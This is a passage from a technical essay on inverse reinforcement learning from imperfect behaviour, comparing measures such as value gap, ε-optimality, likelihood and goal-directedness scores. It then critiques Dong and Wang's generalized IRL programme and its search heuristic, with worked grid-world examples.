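We can break this total into the losses from single actions. Let ℓ(s,a) = V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s,a) be the value the agent loses by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This loss is never negative, and it is zero for every optimal action. Let ℓ^π(s) be its average over the actions the agent's policy takes in s.

Now follow the agent for one step from s. Its choice of action costs it ℓ^π(s) on average. It then arrives in some next state s′ and keeps following its own policy, which costs it a further G(s′), discounted by one step. Therefore

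G(s) = ℓ^π(s) + γ Σ_s′ P^π(s′|s) G(s′)

This is the equation for the value of a policy with losses in place of rewards, so it has the same solution:

G = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ ℓ^π

The entries of the inverse are discounted visit counts. The value gap is therefore the sum, over all states, of the agent's discounted visit count for the state times the value lost by its choice there.

This result is the performance difference lemma, which researchers usually credit to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard (1960). The lemma holds for any two policies, and Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) proves this general version by the same step-by-step argument.

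For example, let the rewards in the two-state world be 0 in A and 1 in B, with γ = 0.9, and let the agent always switch. Switching is optimal in A, but in B it reduces the achievable return by 0.9. Starting from B, the agent is back in B every second step, so its discounted number of visits to B is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26. The gap is therefore 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. The agent's return is 5.26, while the optimal return is 10.

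We can also exchange the roles of the two policies, multiplying the gain available over the observed policy in each state by the optimal policy's discounted visits to that state. If the agent always switches afterwards, staying in B just once gains it 0.47. An optimal agent that starts in B makes ten discounted visits there, and 10 × 0.47 is again 4.74, up to rounding. Kakade and Langford point out a "measure mismatch" here: a policy can leave almost nothing to gain in the states it visits and still be far from optimal. Suppose a prize lies behind two doors, one behind the other, and the agent opens neither. Opening the first door gains nothing if the agent will then stop at the second. A single change of action would gain something only in the space between the doors, which the agent never reaches.

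Shaping the reward with a potential Φ, one of the ambiguities in the reward, doesn't change the value gap. It adds Φ(s) to the value of every policy from state s, so the difference between two policies stays the same. If the observer knows the transitions, every shaped version of a reward gives the same gap, although doubling the reward doubles the gap.

### A corridor beside a cliff

Suppose a corridor has ten squares, with a goal at the end and a cliff alongside. In each square, "left" and "right" both take the agent to the next square, along one side of the corridor or the other. "Off" drops it over the cliff, where it gets no reward from then on. At the goal it gets a reward of 1 in every period. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the first square and never steps off earns a discounted return of 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.49. There is also a side room, which the agent never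 enters, with the same three actions.

We can compare several policies with the optimal policy that keeps left everywhere:

| Observed policy | Policy distance | Value gap from the first square |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps right in five squares | 3.16 | 0 |
| Steps off in the fifth square | 1.41 | 3.49 |
| Steps off in the side room | 1.41 | 0 |
| Steps off one time in a hundred in every corridor square | 0.04 | 0.33 |

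The policy with the largest distance loses no value, whereas stepping off the cliff once loses all of it. By the lemma, taking that step from the fifth square loses 5.31, and the agent makes 0.66 discounted visits to that square, so the total loss is 3.49. In the last row, the agent looks nearly identical to the optimal one but falls before reaching the goal about 10 percent of the time. If we measured distance from the nearest optimal policy, the first distance would be zero and the others would stay the same.

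Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a mild disagreement between how often a model moved correctly and how often it reached the goal. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, and counted any of the tied optimal moves as correct. When one route contained a useless key, the model made slightly more correct moves than without it (76.0 against 74.3 percent) but reached the goal less often (71.4 against 75.5 percent). These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

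In another of their mazes, which also had a useless key, 75 percent of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. This pattern would lead an observer to suspect that the model valued the key, but neither the policy distance nor the value gap measures whether errors go in the same direction.

The corridor example makes the policy distance look like a worse measure than it is, because all the errors in it are the agent's own. Dong and Wang also want to allow for errors in the observer's record. A camera that misreads one move in ten is as likely to do so beside a cliff as anywhere else, but the value gap would treat a misreading there as a disastrous move. Counting all errors equally therefore makes sense for recording errors, but the consequences matter for the agent's own errors, since most agents take more care near a cliff.

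### Tolerating a known amount of loss

An observer can accept every reward under which the observed policy is good enough, instead of looking for the one that makes it look best. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) call a policy ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimal value in every state, that is, if V^π(s) ≥ V⋆(s) − ε for all s.

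In the two-state world, an agent that goes to B and stays there is exactly optimal only if R(B) ≥ R(A). If A were the better state, the agent would lose nine times the difference in rewards, so if we assume only that it is ε-optimal, we can conclude that R(B) ≥ R(A) − ε/9. The agent that always switches is exactly optimal only if the two rewards are equal, but it is ε-optimal as long as they differ by at most 0.21ε.

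The tolerance ε is in units of reward, so it has meaning only once the observer fixes the reward's scale. Any policy is ε-optimal for any reward if that reward is scaled down enough. Even with a fixed scale, the observer rarely knows ε. An earlier Bayesian model treated it as unknown and gave it a prior density of e^(−ε), which makes small losses more likely than large ones. Tossou and Dimitrakakis found this model hard to use because the observer has to find all the rewards for which a policy is ε-optimal. They replaced the explicit tolerance with a single set of parameters that describes both the policy and the value function.

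A tolerance can be more informative when the observer also sees an optimal agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who has the policies of one optimal agent and several worse ones. The observer also knows a bound ξ on each worse agent's value gap. The motivating example is a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and talented young drivers.

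They prove that a reward fits all this evidence exactly when it meets two conditions. First, the reward must equal a shaping term minus a non-negative loss for each action that the optimal agent avoids. Second, for each worse agent, the losses of its actions, weighted by its visits, must add up to at most ξ from every starting state. This second condition is the performance difference lemma with a limit on the total. It is linear in the losses, so it is easy to check.

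Suppose the observer sees one agent go to B and stay there, and knows that this is optimal and that rewards are between 0 and 1. Then B's reward exceeds A's by anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose the observer also sees a second agent that always switches, and knows that its gap is at most 1. If this agent starts in B, it loses 4.74 times the difference in rewards, so the difference is at most 0.21.

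The second agent helps only if it takes actions that the optimal agent avoids and still does nearly as well. The observer needs more data if the second agent takes some of those actions only rarely. The bound only rules out large losses, so a constant reward still fits. To exclude a constant reward, the observer would have to know that the second agent loses at least some minimum amount.

Such a bound may also be hard to get without knowing the reward. A racing team could derive one from lap times, but only by assuming that drivers care about lap times. Dong and Wang's problem provides just one policy, which may contain errors, and no optimal agent to compare it with.

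### Likelihood, and why the noise hides the scale

For a soft-optimal agent, the logarithm of each action's probability is a loss in disguise. Rearranging the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives

log π(a|s) = −(V(s) − Q(s,a)) / σ

where V and Q are the soft values. The log-likelihood of a record of behaviour is the sum of these terms over all the observed actions. It is therefore the total soft loss along the record, divided by −σ. A reward under which the agent made many costly choices gets a low likelihood. Tied actions are equally probable, and costly errors are exponentially less probable than cheap ones. Likelihood thus takes account of costs and visits, as the value gap does, and the observer can calculate it from a record of states and actions.

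We can infer the size of the rewards from behaviour only relative to the noise, because doubling both the rewards and the noise parameter σ leaves every probability unchanged. Tossou and Dimitrakakis note that with unconstrained reward weights and a uniform prior over the parameters, the noise parameter can take any positive value.

The agent's measured loss depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for the rewards and σ. With rewards of 0 and 1 and σ = 1, the soft-optimal agent in the two-state world makes the wrong move 29 percent of the time. Each wrong move reduces its return by 0.9, so it loses 2.6 over ten discounted steps. Doubling both the rewards and σ leaves its behaviour unchanged but doubles the loss to 5.2.

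One way to remove the scale is to restrict the parameters. Tossou and Dimitrakakis also tried requiring the value weights to be non-negative and add up to one, and penalizing the amount of noise. This made the optimization harder and did not improve the results.

Another way is to report a ratio. An agent that chooses at random in the two-state world loses 4.5, so the soft-optimal agent is 42 percent of the way from random to optimal, whatever the scale. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use such a ratio, but replace the optimal policy with the best one that the agent is capable of:

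(agent's return − random return) / (best return within its capabilities − random return)

To estimate those capabilities, they tested language models from early 2025 or before on the parts of a task separately. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. The models took fewer measurements per block when estimating height was one step in building something than when it was the whole task, so they were doing worse than they could have.

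This distinction helps when inferring goals, because failure caused by a lack of ability is weak evidence of what an agent wants. However, Everitt and colleagues gave the models their goal. An observer who has to guess the goal gets a different ratio for each guess, and for a constant reward the ratio is undefined, since it is zero divided by zero.

### Residuals and wasted money

Inverse optimization infers the objective of an optimization process from the solutions it produces. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, allow those solutions to be only nearly optimal. They substitute the observed choice into the conditions that an exact optimum would satisfy, then look for an objective that makes the violations, called optimality residuals, small.

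In an MDP, a policy π is optimal if (P^π − P^a)(I − γP^π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a, so violations of this condition can measure how far the policy is from optimal. For the agent that always switches between states A and B, with rewards of 0 and 1, the states' values are 4.74 and 5.26. In B it moves to A when it could have stayed, which violates the condition by 0.53. If the observer knows the policy and the transitions, the left-hand side is linear in R, and a linear programme can find the reward with the smallest total violation.

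A policy can have small residuals and still lose a lot of value. Discounting the residual of 0.53 gives 0.47, which is what the agent would gain by staying in B once, and the policy's value gap is ten times that gain. In general, the gap can be as large as the largest single-step gain times 1/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times that gain when γ = 0.99.

The counterpart of the value gap in inverse optimization is the duality gap. The optimal values V⋆ solve a linear programme that minimizes the average of V(s) over the starting states, subject to V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state and action. Any V that satisfies these constraints is at least as high as V⋆ in every state. The duality gap is the average of V over the starting states minus the average value of the observed policy. It is an upper bound on the policy's average value gap, and the lowest such bound equals the value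 gap.

*Imputing a variational inequality function or a convex objective function* minimizes a weighted sum of two terms. One is a duality gap or a residual, which measures how far the fitted behaviour is from optimal, and the other is the distance between the fitted behaviour and the observations. This separates the agent's mistakes from the observer's recording errors, whereas the policy distance combines them in one number. The observer still has to choose the weights.

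A constant reward makes the value gap and all the residuals zero. Economists who study consumers avoid the equivalent problem by assuming that people prefer more to less, which lets them measure mistakes without knowing the consumer's utility function.

Suppose that on Monday apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and someone buys four apples and one loaf for 9. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the same person buys one apple and four loaves, again for 9. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only 6. Each choice therefore implies that the basket bought that day is better than the other, so no fixed utility function that increases with quantity can explain both choices.

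Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index for such cases in the early 1970s. He multiplied every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and counted a rejected basket as evidence only if the person could have bought it with the reduced budget. The index is the largest e that removes all the contradictions. Here it is 2/3, which we can interpret as the person wasting up to a third of their money. In 1990, Hal Varian proposed allowing a different reduction for each purchase. In this example, reducing only one day's budget by just over a third removes the contradictions, so a mistake on one day can explain the data.

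These indices are meaningful because prices provide a unit of loss that doesn't depend on the utility function, but an agent in a grid usually faces no prices. The indices also detect only mistakes that lead to contradictions. If a person could never have afforded on one day the basket they bought on another, even random purchases would get a perfect score.

### When the goal is unknown

Instead of fixing a goal first, an observer can ask how well any goal in some class would have predicted the behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a measure. For a given reward R, they consider the soft-optimal policies with every level of noise. They score each one by the log-probability it gives to the agent's actions, minus the log-probability from guessing uniformly, and take the best score. If the reward is unknown, they also maximize over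 a class of rewards:

max over R and σ of E_π Σ_t [ log π_{R,σ}(a_t|s_t) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of actions.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and makes one move. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting soft-optimal policy does too. The mouse's moves have an average log-probability of −0.50 under that policy, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

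Rescaling the reward doesn't change the score, because the noise level adjusts to each reward. With a fixed noise level, the mouse that always finds the cheese would look more strongly directed at the reward if we doubled it. Its average log-probability would rise from −0.13, with a reward of 1 for cheese and −1 for none, to −0.018, with rewards of 2 and −2.

A constant reward predicts uniformly random behaviour, so it scores zero. This is an important advantage over the value gap and the residuals, which a constant reward fits perfectly. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues allow σ to be negative, which reverses the agent's preferences. They suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than random, but this only helps an observer who already knows which reward the agent is supposed to seek.

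The score also depends on which rewards are allowed. If rewards in the two-state world can depend only on the state, any reward that makes switching likely in A makes staying equally likely in B. Over a long record, no such reward predicts the actions of an agent that always switches any better than guessing does, so the agent's score is close to zero even though its behaviour is perfectly regular. If rewards can also depend on the action, a reward for switching predicts everything the agent does, and the agent gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, which is why they measure goals over other variables, such as states.

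They tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. As they replaced more of an optimal agent's moves with random ones, the scores fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best-fitting reward over states. In a second experiment they kept the agent optimal and made its task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a reward for those squares alone predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

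A high score shows that some reward in the class predicts the behaviour, but that reward may not be the agent's own. When the class is a neural network, as in these experiments, the search may also miss the best reward, so the computed score is only a lower bound. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently in the first state and then spend their time in different states.

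Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random movement is then indistinguishable from optimal pursuit of the black hole, and whether we call the mouse goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. They conclude that the score describes the fit between a model and a system. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree. They describe their score as the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning already compares how well different models fit, so an observer using it can accept that the score describes fit, but then can't treat it as a fact about the agent alone.

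| Measure | What the observer must supply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy distance | A policy to compare with | Visits, costs and near ties |
| Value gap | Reward, transitions, discount factor and starting states | Errors in states the agent never reaches |
| ε-optimality | Reward, transitions, discount factor, a tolerance and a reward scale | How often the agent errs, and where |
| Soft-optimal likelihood | Reward, transitions, discount factor and a model of the noise | Whether the rewards are large or the noise is small |
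| Optimality residuals | Reward, transitions, discount factor and a rule against constant rewards | How small errors add up over time |
| Afriat's and Varian's indices | Prices and purchases | Mistakes that cause no contradiction |
| Goal-directedness with an unknown goal | A class of rewards and the ability to try out policies in the environment | Goals outside the class, and whether the agent seeks or avoids what it affects |

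## Writing the search for unknown rewards, transitions, actions and states as one optimization problem

Dong and Wang combine the policy distance with the optimality condition in a single optimization problem. The observer looks for a deterministic policy as close as possible to the observed one, and for values of the unknown parts of the MDP that make this policy optimal. If Π₀ is the observed policy matrix, the programme is

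minimize ‖Π − Π₀‖_F subject to

1. (P^π − P^a)(I − γP^π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a
2. P^π(s) = Σ_a Π(s,a) P^a(s), for every state s
3. Σ_a Π(s,a) = 1, for every state s
4. Π(s,a) is 0 or 1, for every state s and action a

Anything the observer doesn't know about R or the tables P^a is a variable too.

Constraint 1 is the optimality condition that Ng and Russell apply to the observed policy. Here it applies to Π instead, so the observed policy may contain errors. Constraint 2 builds the transition table for Π. For each state s, the entries of Π select one row P^a(s), which contains the next-state probabilities for action a in state s. Constraints 3 and 4 ensure that Π chooses exactly one action in every state.

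For a deterministic observed policy, the minimum is zero if the policy is optimal in some MDP consistent with the observer's knowledge. If the observer has to change the policy's action in k states to reach an optimal policy, the minimum is √(2k).

The binary entries make the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two permitted solutions is also permitted, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. The midpoint between two different deterministic policies has entries of ½, which constraint 4 forbids. The problem would still be non-convex without that constraint, because Π also appears inside the inverse in constraint 1.

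We can remove the inverse by treating the state values V as variables. For every state and action, we require

R(s) + γP^a(s)V ≤ V(s) ≤ R(s) + γP^a(s)V + M(1 − Π(s,a))

where M is a large constant. If Π selects the action, the last term vanishes and the two inequalities become an equality. Otherwise M makes the right-hand inequality irrelevant. V therefore satisfies Bellman's equation, and Π chooses an action that achieves the maximum. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe a similar use of binary variables for ordinary linear programmes.

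If the observer knows the transitions, everything in this version is linear except the binary requirement. Even the squared distance is linear, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Standard mixed-integer solvers can then find a guaranteed optimum, although their running time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the problem is no longer linear, because P^a(s)V is a product of two unknowns. Dong and Wang use a heuristic search instead.

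### Constraints for each unknown part

The basic programme leaves the unknown parts of the MDP unrestricted. Dong and Wang add constraints or penalties according to what is missing:

| Unknown part | New variables | Constraints or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | R(s) for each state | −R_max ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max; add λ‖R‖₀ or λ‖R‖₁ to the objective |
| Transitions of action a₁ | The unknown entries of P^a₁ | No entry is negative; every row sums to 1 |
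| Action a₁ | T(a), which is 0 or 1, for each candidate a | Σ_a T(a) = 1; P^a₁ = Σ_a T(a) P^a |
| State s₁ | T(s), which is 0 or 1, for each candidate s | Σ_s T(s) = 1; P^a = Σ_s T(s) P̃^(a,s) for every action a |

‖R‖₁ is the sparsity penalty from Ng and Russell's programme, and ‖R‖₀ is the number of states with a non-zero reward.

The transition constraints require only that each row be a probability distribution, and the objective doesn't favour one such distribution over another. In the two-state world, going to B is optimal however unreliable "switch" is, so a solver could return any success probability for "switch".

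The observer sees when the agent takes an unknown action but doesn't know what the action does. It might move the agent right or diagonally, for example. The variable T selects one candidate effect, and that candidate's transition table becomes the table for the unknown action.

An unknown state can affect the result of every action, so each candidate s comes with a set of transition tables P̃^(a,s), one for each action. T selects one of these sets. The reward vector doesn't change with T, so this version treats uncertainty about states entirely as uncertainty about transitions.

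If several parts are unknown, the observer combines the corresponding constraints. There are none for the discount factor, which the programme takes as given.

### Solving a blocked-square puzzle by hand

Consider a grid with six squares, where 6 is the goal:

| 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | **2** | **3** |

Squares 2 and 3 are covered, and the observer knows that exactly one of them is blocked. The agent gets a reward of 1 in each period at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Every move succeeds unless a wall or the blocked square is in the way, in which case the agent stays put. Once the agent reaches the goal, it stays there.

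There are four actions and two candidates, so the observer needs eight transition tables of size 6 × 6. Because moves are certain, each row of these tables has a single 1 and five zeros. We can therefore write each table as a column that lists the next square:

| From | 2 blocked: up | right | down | left | 3 blocked: up | right | down | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
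| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

For instance, the row for moving right from square 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) if square 2 is blocked and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) if square 3 is blocked.

Suppose the observed policy is to go right from squares 1, 4 and 5. The observer can't see what the agent would do under the covers, but Π₀ needs a row for every state. We can enter "up" for both covered squares, since this is the best move from whichever one is open and has no effect in the other. Any action will do for the goal. The values of the observed policy are then:

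| Candidate | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) | V(5) | V(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocked | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 blocked | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

If square 2 is blocked, an agent that goes right from square 1 bumps into the obstacle forever. Going up would take it to square 4, which has a value of 8.1, so the optimality condition fails at square 1 by 8.1. If square 3 is blocked, going right takes the agent to square 2, which also has a value of 8.1. No other move from square 1 leads to a higher value, and the remaining squares satisfy the condition, so the observed policy is optimal and the distance is zero.

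The observer could still suppose that square 2 is blocked and that the arrow in square 1 is an error. Changing that arrow to "up" makes the policy optimal, at a distance of √2. The programme therefore selects square 3 as the blocked square. This conclusion depends on one arrow, so an observer who misread it would get the wrong answer.

Now suppose the agent goes up from square 1 and otherwise behaves as before. If 2 is blocked, this is the only sensible route. If 3 is blocked, the routes through 2 and 4 are equally short, so going up is still optimal. Both candidates have a distance of zero, so the programme has two solutions.

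Random slips, like those in Dong and Wang's grid, would not separate the candidates, because squares 2 and 4 are mirror images when 3 is blocked. Data from a soft-optimal agent would separate them, because such an agent goes right and up from square 1 equally often if 3 is blocked, but goes up more often if 2 is blocked.

### Unknown states and actions as a list of models

With two candidates, the observer could solve the problem twice and keep the candidate with the smaller distance. The selector T combines these two problems into one. It has to be binary because a value of ½ for each candidate would describe a different world, where either square could be blocked on any attempt to enter it.

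The observer must therefore describe every possibility in full before starting. Dong and Wang acknowledge that they assume the candidates' transition tables are available, and that the observer would otherwise face a more complex joint learning problem. The programme does not cover discovering an action or obstacle that nobody had thought of.

If the true model is missing from the list, a wrong one may still fit perfectly, so the observer cannot tell from the distance that the list is incomplete. Suppose both covered squares in the small grid are open. An agent that goes right from square 1 is behaving optimally, since it can reach the goal in three moves through square 2. But the observer has listed only the two models with a blocked square, so the programme selects the one in which square 3 is blocked, with a distance of zero.

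Dong and Wang say that extending the method to several unknown parts is not difficult, and suggest adding a set of constraints for each one. This works for actions, because each unknown action has its own transition table. But with two blocked squares, two selectors would each determine the same tables, so the observer needs one selector over combinations of squares instead. If two out of ten covered squares are blocked, there are 45 combinations, which require 180 transition tables when there are four actions.

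### The zero-reward solution

We could solve the blocked-square puzzle because we knew the reward. Suppose instead that the observer knows everything except the reward, and that the observed policy is deterministic. A zero reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. The policy distance is then zero, and so is the sparsity penalty.

Neither term can be negative, so no other reward can do better than the zero reward. If λ is positive, every other reward incurs a penalty, so the zero reward is the only solution to the programme Dong and Wang print. If λ is zero, it ties with all the other rewards that explain the observed policy exactly. The bound R_max doesn't rule out the zero reward, because it excludes only large rewards.

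The problem remains if the observed policy is random, because a zero reward lets the observer choose the deterministic policy nearest to the observed one, and no reward allows a smaller distance. If an action is also unknown, a zero reward fits every candidate action equally well, so the programme cannot identify the action either. Dong and Wang nevertheless report non-zero rewards close to the true ones, so their implementation presumably included a condition that the printed programme lacks.

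Ng and Russell's programme also allows a zero reward, but its margin term favours other rewards as long as the sparsity weight is below the critical value that Zhu and colleagues derive. Dong and Wang keep the sparsity penalty but replace the margin with the policy distance, so nothing in their objective favours a non-zero reward.

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) adds a linear normalization constraint on the reward to avoid trivial solutions. The choice of constraint matters, because requiring only that the rewards add up to 1 rules out the zero reward but still allows an equal positive reward in every state, which also makes every policy optimal. The penalty ‖R‖₀ would discourage this reward, which is non-zero everywhere, but ‖R‖₁ would not, because it is the same for all non-negative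 rewards that add up to 1.

Normalization can fail even with the ‖R‖₀ penalty. In the six-square grid with square 3 blocked, a reward of 1 in square 3 alone is as sparse as possible, but the agent can never reach that square, so every policy is again optimal.

A margin deals with all these cases, but requiring one in every state would exclude the true reward. At the goal, all four actions have the same result, so none can be strictly better than the others. In square 1, going up and going right tie if square 3 is blocked.

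We can instead require that the gaps between the policy's action and the next-best one add up to at least 1 over all the states. With the true reward and square 3 blocked, the gaps are 0.9 in squares 2 and 4, 1 in square 5, and zero elsewhere. They add up to 2.8, so the true reward passes. Any reward that makes every policy optimal has a total gap of zero and fails. The threshold of 1 also prevents the observer from shrinking the rewards towards zero to reduce the ‖R‖₁ penalty.

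*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* includes a soft margin as another option in its 2026 taxonomy of optimization models. The demonstrated action should beat each alternative by a fixed amount, and extra variables absorb any shortfall, which is penalized. Ties then add to the penalty without making the problem unsolvable. A zero reward falls short everywhere and incurs the full penalty. With known transitions and a deterministic policy, the problem is a convex quadratic programme.

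### Origins in inverse optimization

GIRL belongs to the field of inverse optimization, where researchers had already studied similar problems. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, start with an optimization problem, a set of costs and a solution that may not be optimal. They look for the smallest change to the costs that would make the solution optimal.

One of their examples comes from the study of earthquakes. Geologists divide a region into cells and have rough estimates of how long seismic waves take to cross each one. They record when the waves arrive at their stations and, assuming the waves took the fastest paths, use the arrival times to correct the estimates.

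Ahuja and Orlin prove that the inverse of a linear programme is also a linear programme if we measure the change in the costs by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest one. The optimality conditions of a linear programme contain products of the solution with other variables, which become linear once we fix the solution. The costs also enter these conditions linearly.

The same approach works for an MDP, because its optimal values solve a linear programme. Chan and colleagues credit Erkin and colleagues (2010) with using this to infer rewards. The inverse problem keeps the programme's inequalities and adds an equality for the observed action. When the transitions are known, these constraints are linear in R and V, so the observer can efficiently find the reward closest to an initial estimate.

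Ahuja and Orlin keep the observed solution fixed and change the costs as little as possible. Dong and Wang's GIRL instead changes the observed policy as little as possible and lets the reward vary freely within its bounds. GIRL therefore doesn't penalize a zero reward, while Ahuja and Orlin's problem penalizes it more the further it is from the initial estimate.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, combine an initial estimate with an allowance for mistakes. They minimize the agent's value gap plus α times the squared distance between the inferred costs and the estimate. Costs are negative rewards, so in the two-state world we can use estimated rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B. We assume the agent always switches and is equally likely to start in either state. Junca and Leiva multiply values by 1 − γ, which makes the value gap 0.45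 times the difference between the rewards. With α = 1, the best rewards are 0.225 for A and 0.775 for B, a compromise between the estimate and the behaviour. With α at or below 0.45, the estimate has too little weight to prevent a constant reward, and the best reward is ½ in both states.

The version without an allowance for mistakes has a solution even when the agent is suboptimal, because the permitted range of costs includes zero, and a zero cost makes any agent optimal. Junca and Leiva overlook this when they say that no solution exists.

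Their use of the value gap also avoids two difficulties with the policy distance. Chan and colleagues note that minimizing the general form of GIRL's objective, the distance from an observed decision to the nearest optimal one, is NP-hard for convex problems in general. This distance can also jump when the parameters barely change. In the two-state world, an agent that goes to B and stays has a distance of 0 if B's reward is 0.001 higher than A's, and a distance of 2 if it is 0.001 lower, though its value gap in the second case is only 0.009.

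The distance has a statistical advantage in some settings. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem that minimizing it leads, as observations accumulate, to parameters that predict decisions as well as any in the permitted class. But the theorem requires a strictly convex problem, and the linear programme for an MDP is not strictly convex. GIRL also starts from a single policy matrix, so it has no growing set of independent decisions to average over.

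Earlier work had inferred transitions too. In an MDP's linear programme, the transition probabilities are coefficients in the constraints, so learning them means learning which solutions are possible as well as which are desirable. *Linear programming system identification* (2005) seeks the objective and constraint matrix of a linear programme from inputs and approximately optimal decisions. *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP* had also used the word "generalized" for estimating costs and transitions together, but it assumes optimal behaviour. Dong and Wang's contribution is to put rewards, transitions, candidate actions and candidate states into the same programme while allowing for errors in the policy.

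There is little sign that other researchers have built on this programme. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists Dong and Wang's paper only as a preprint. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* still presents inverse reinforcement learning with known states, actions and transitions and lists unknown dynamics and suboptimal demonstrations among its limitations.

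## The global search heuristic and its grid-world results

Dong and Wang solve their programme by trying out policies. The observer first sets a noise threshold η, the largest number of noisy states to allow for, where a noisy state is one in which the observed action is not optimal. Their Algorithm 1 then runs as follows:

1. Choose η of the states.
2. Assign an action to each of them and keep the observed action everywhere else. This gives a complete policy Π.
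3. With Π fixed, look for values of the unknown parts of the MDP that make Π optimal.
4. If such values exist, and Π is at least as close to the observed policy as the best policy so far, store them. If the task has a sparsity penalty, compare distance plus penalty instead.
5. Repeat for every assignment of actions and every set of η states.

Step 2 may assign a state the action it already had, so the search also covers policies with fewer than η changes. If the solver solves every subproblem exactly, the result is the closest fitting policy among all those with at most η changes. The method is a heuristic only because it does not search policies with more than η changes.

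Take the agent in the two-state world that always switches between A and B, and suppose we know everything except the rewards. With η = 1 there are two states to choose from and two actions to assign, which makes four subproblems:

| State chosen | Action assigned | Resulting policy | Rewards that fit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | go to A and stay | R(A) ≥ R(B) | 1.41 |
| A | switch | always switch | R(A) = R(B) | 0 |
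| B | stay | go to B and stay | R(B) ≥ R(A) | 1.41 |
| B | switch | always switch | R(A) = R(B) | 0 |

If we allow constant rewards, the algorithm returns one, because its distance is zero, the smallest possible. If we exclude them by requiring a minimum total margin, the second and fourth rows drop out and the other two tie. Step 4 accepts ties, so the third row replaces the first, and the algorithm infers that the agent wants to be in B. If we had listed B before A, it would have inferred that the agent wants to be in A. The behaviour is symmetrical, so no method could find the right answer here, but the algorithm doesn't report the tie.

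### How the work grows

With n states and |A| actions, the number of subproblems is |A|^η times the number of ways to choose η states out of n. For four actions and η = 4:

| States | Sets of four states | Subproblems | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12,650 | 3,238,400 | 54 minutes |
| 100 | 3.9 million | 1.0 billion | 12 days |
| 400 | 1.05 billion | 269 billion | 8.5 years |
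| 900 | 27 billion | 7.0 trillion | 220 years |

Dong and Wang use these grid sizes in their experiments and report results with four noisy states for each. They describe the algorithm as quite efficient but do not report running times or thresholds. On the largest grid, they must have used a smaller threshold or an unreported shortcut.

Much of this work is repeated. On the 5 × 5 grid, only 1,089,526 of the 3,238,400 policies are distinct, and the search solves the subproblem for the observed policy 12,650 times. The search order is also inefficient. In a task without a penalty, we could start with the observed policy, then try the policies with one change, then those with two, and stop at the first one that fits. If the agent made a single mistake, we would solve at most 76 subproblems.

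The method also works poorly when the agent chooses at random in some states. Π has to be deterministic, so η must be at least the number of states in which the observed policy is random. For the agent that tosses a coin at each of the 16 ties on the open 5 × 5 grid, the observer would need η = 16, and the search would involve nearly nine quadrillion subproblems.

### When a subproblem is linear

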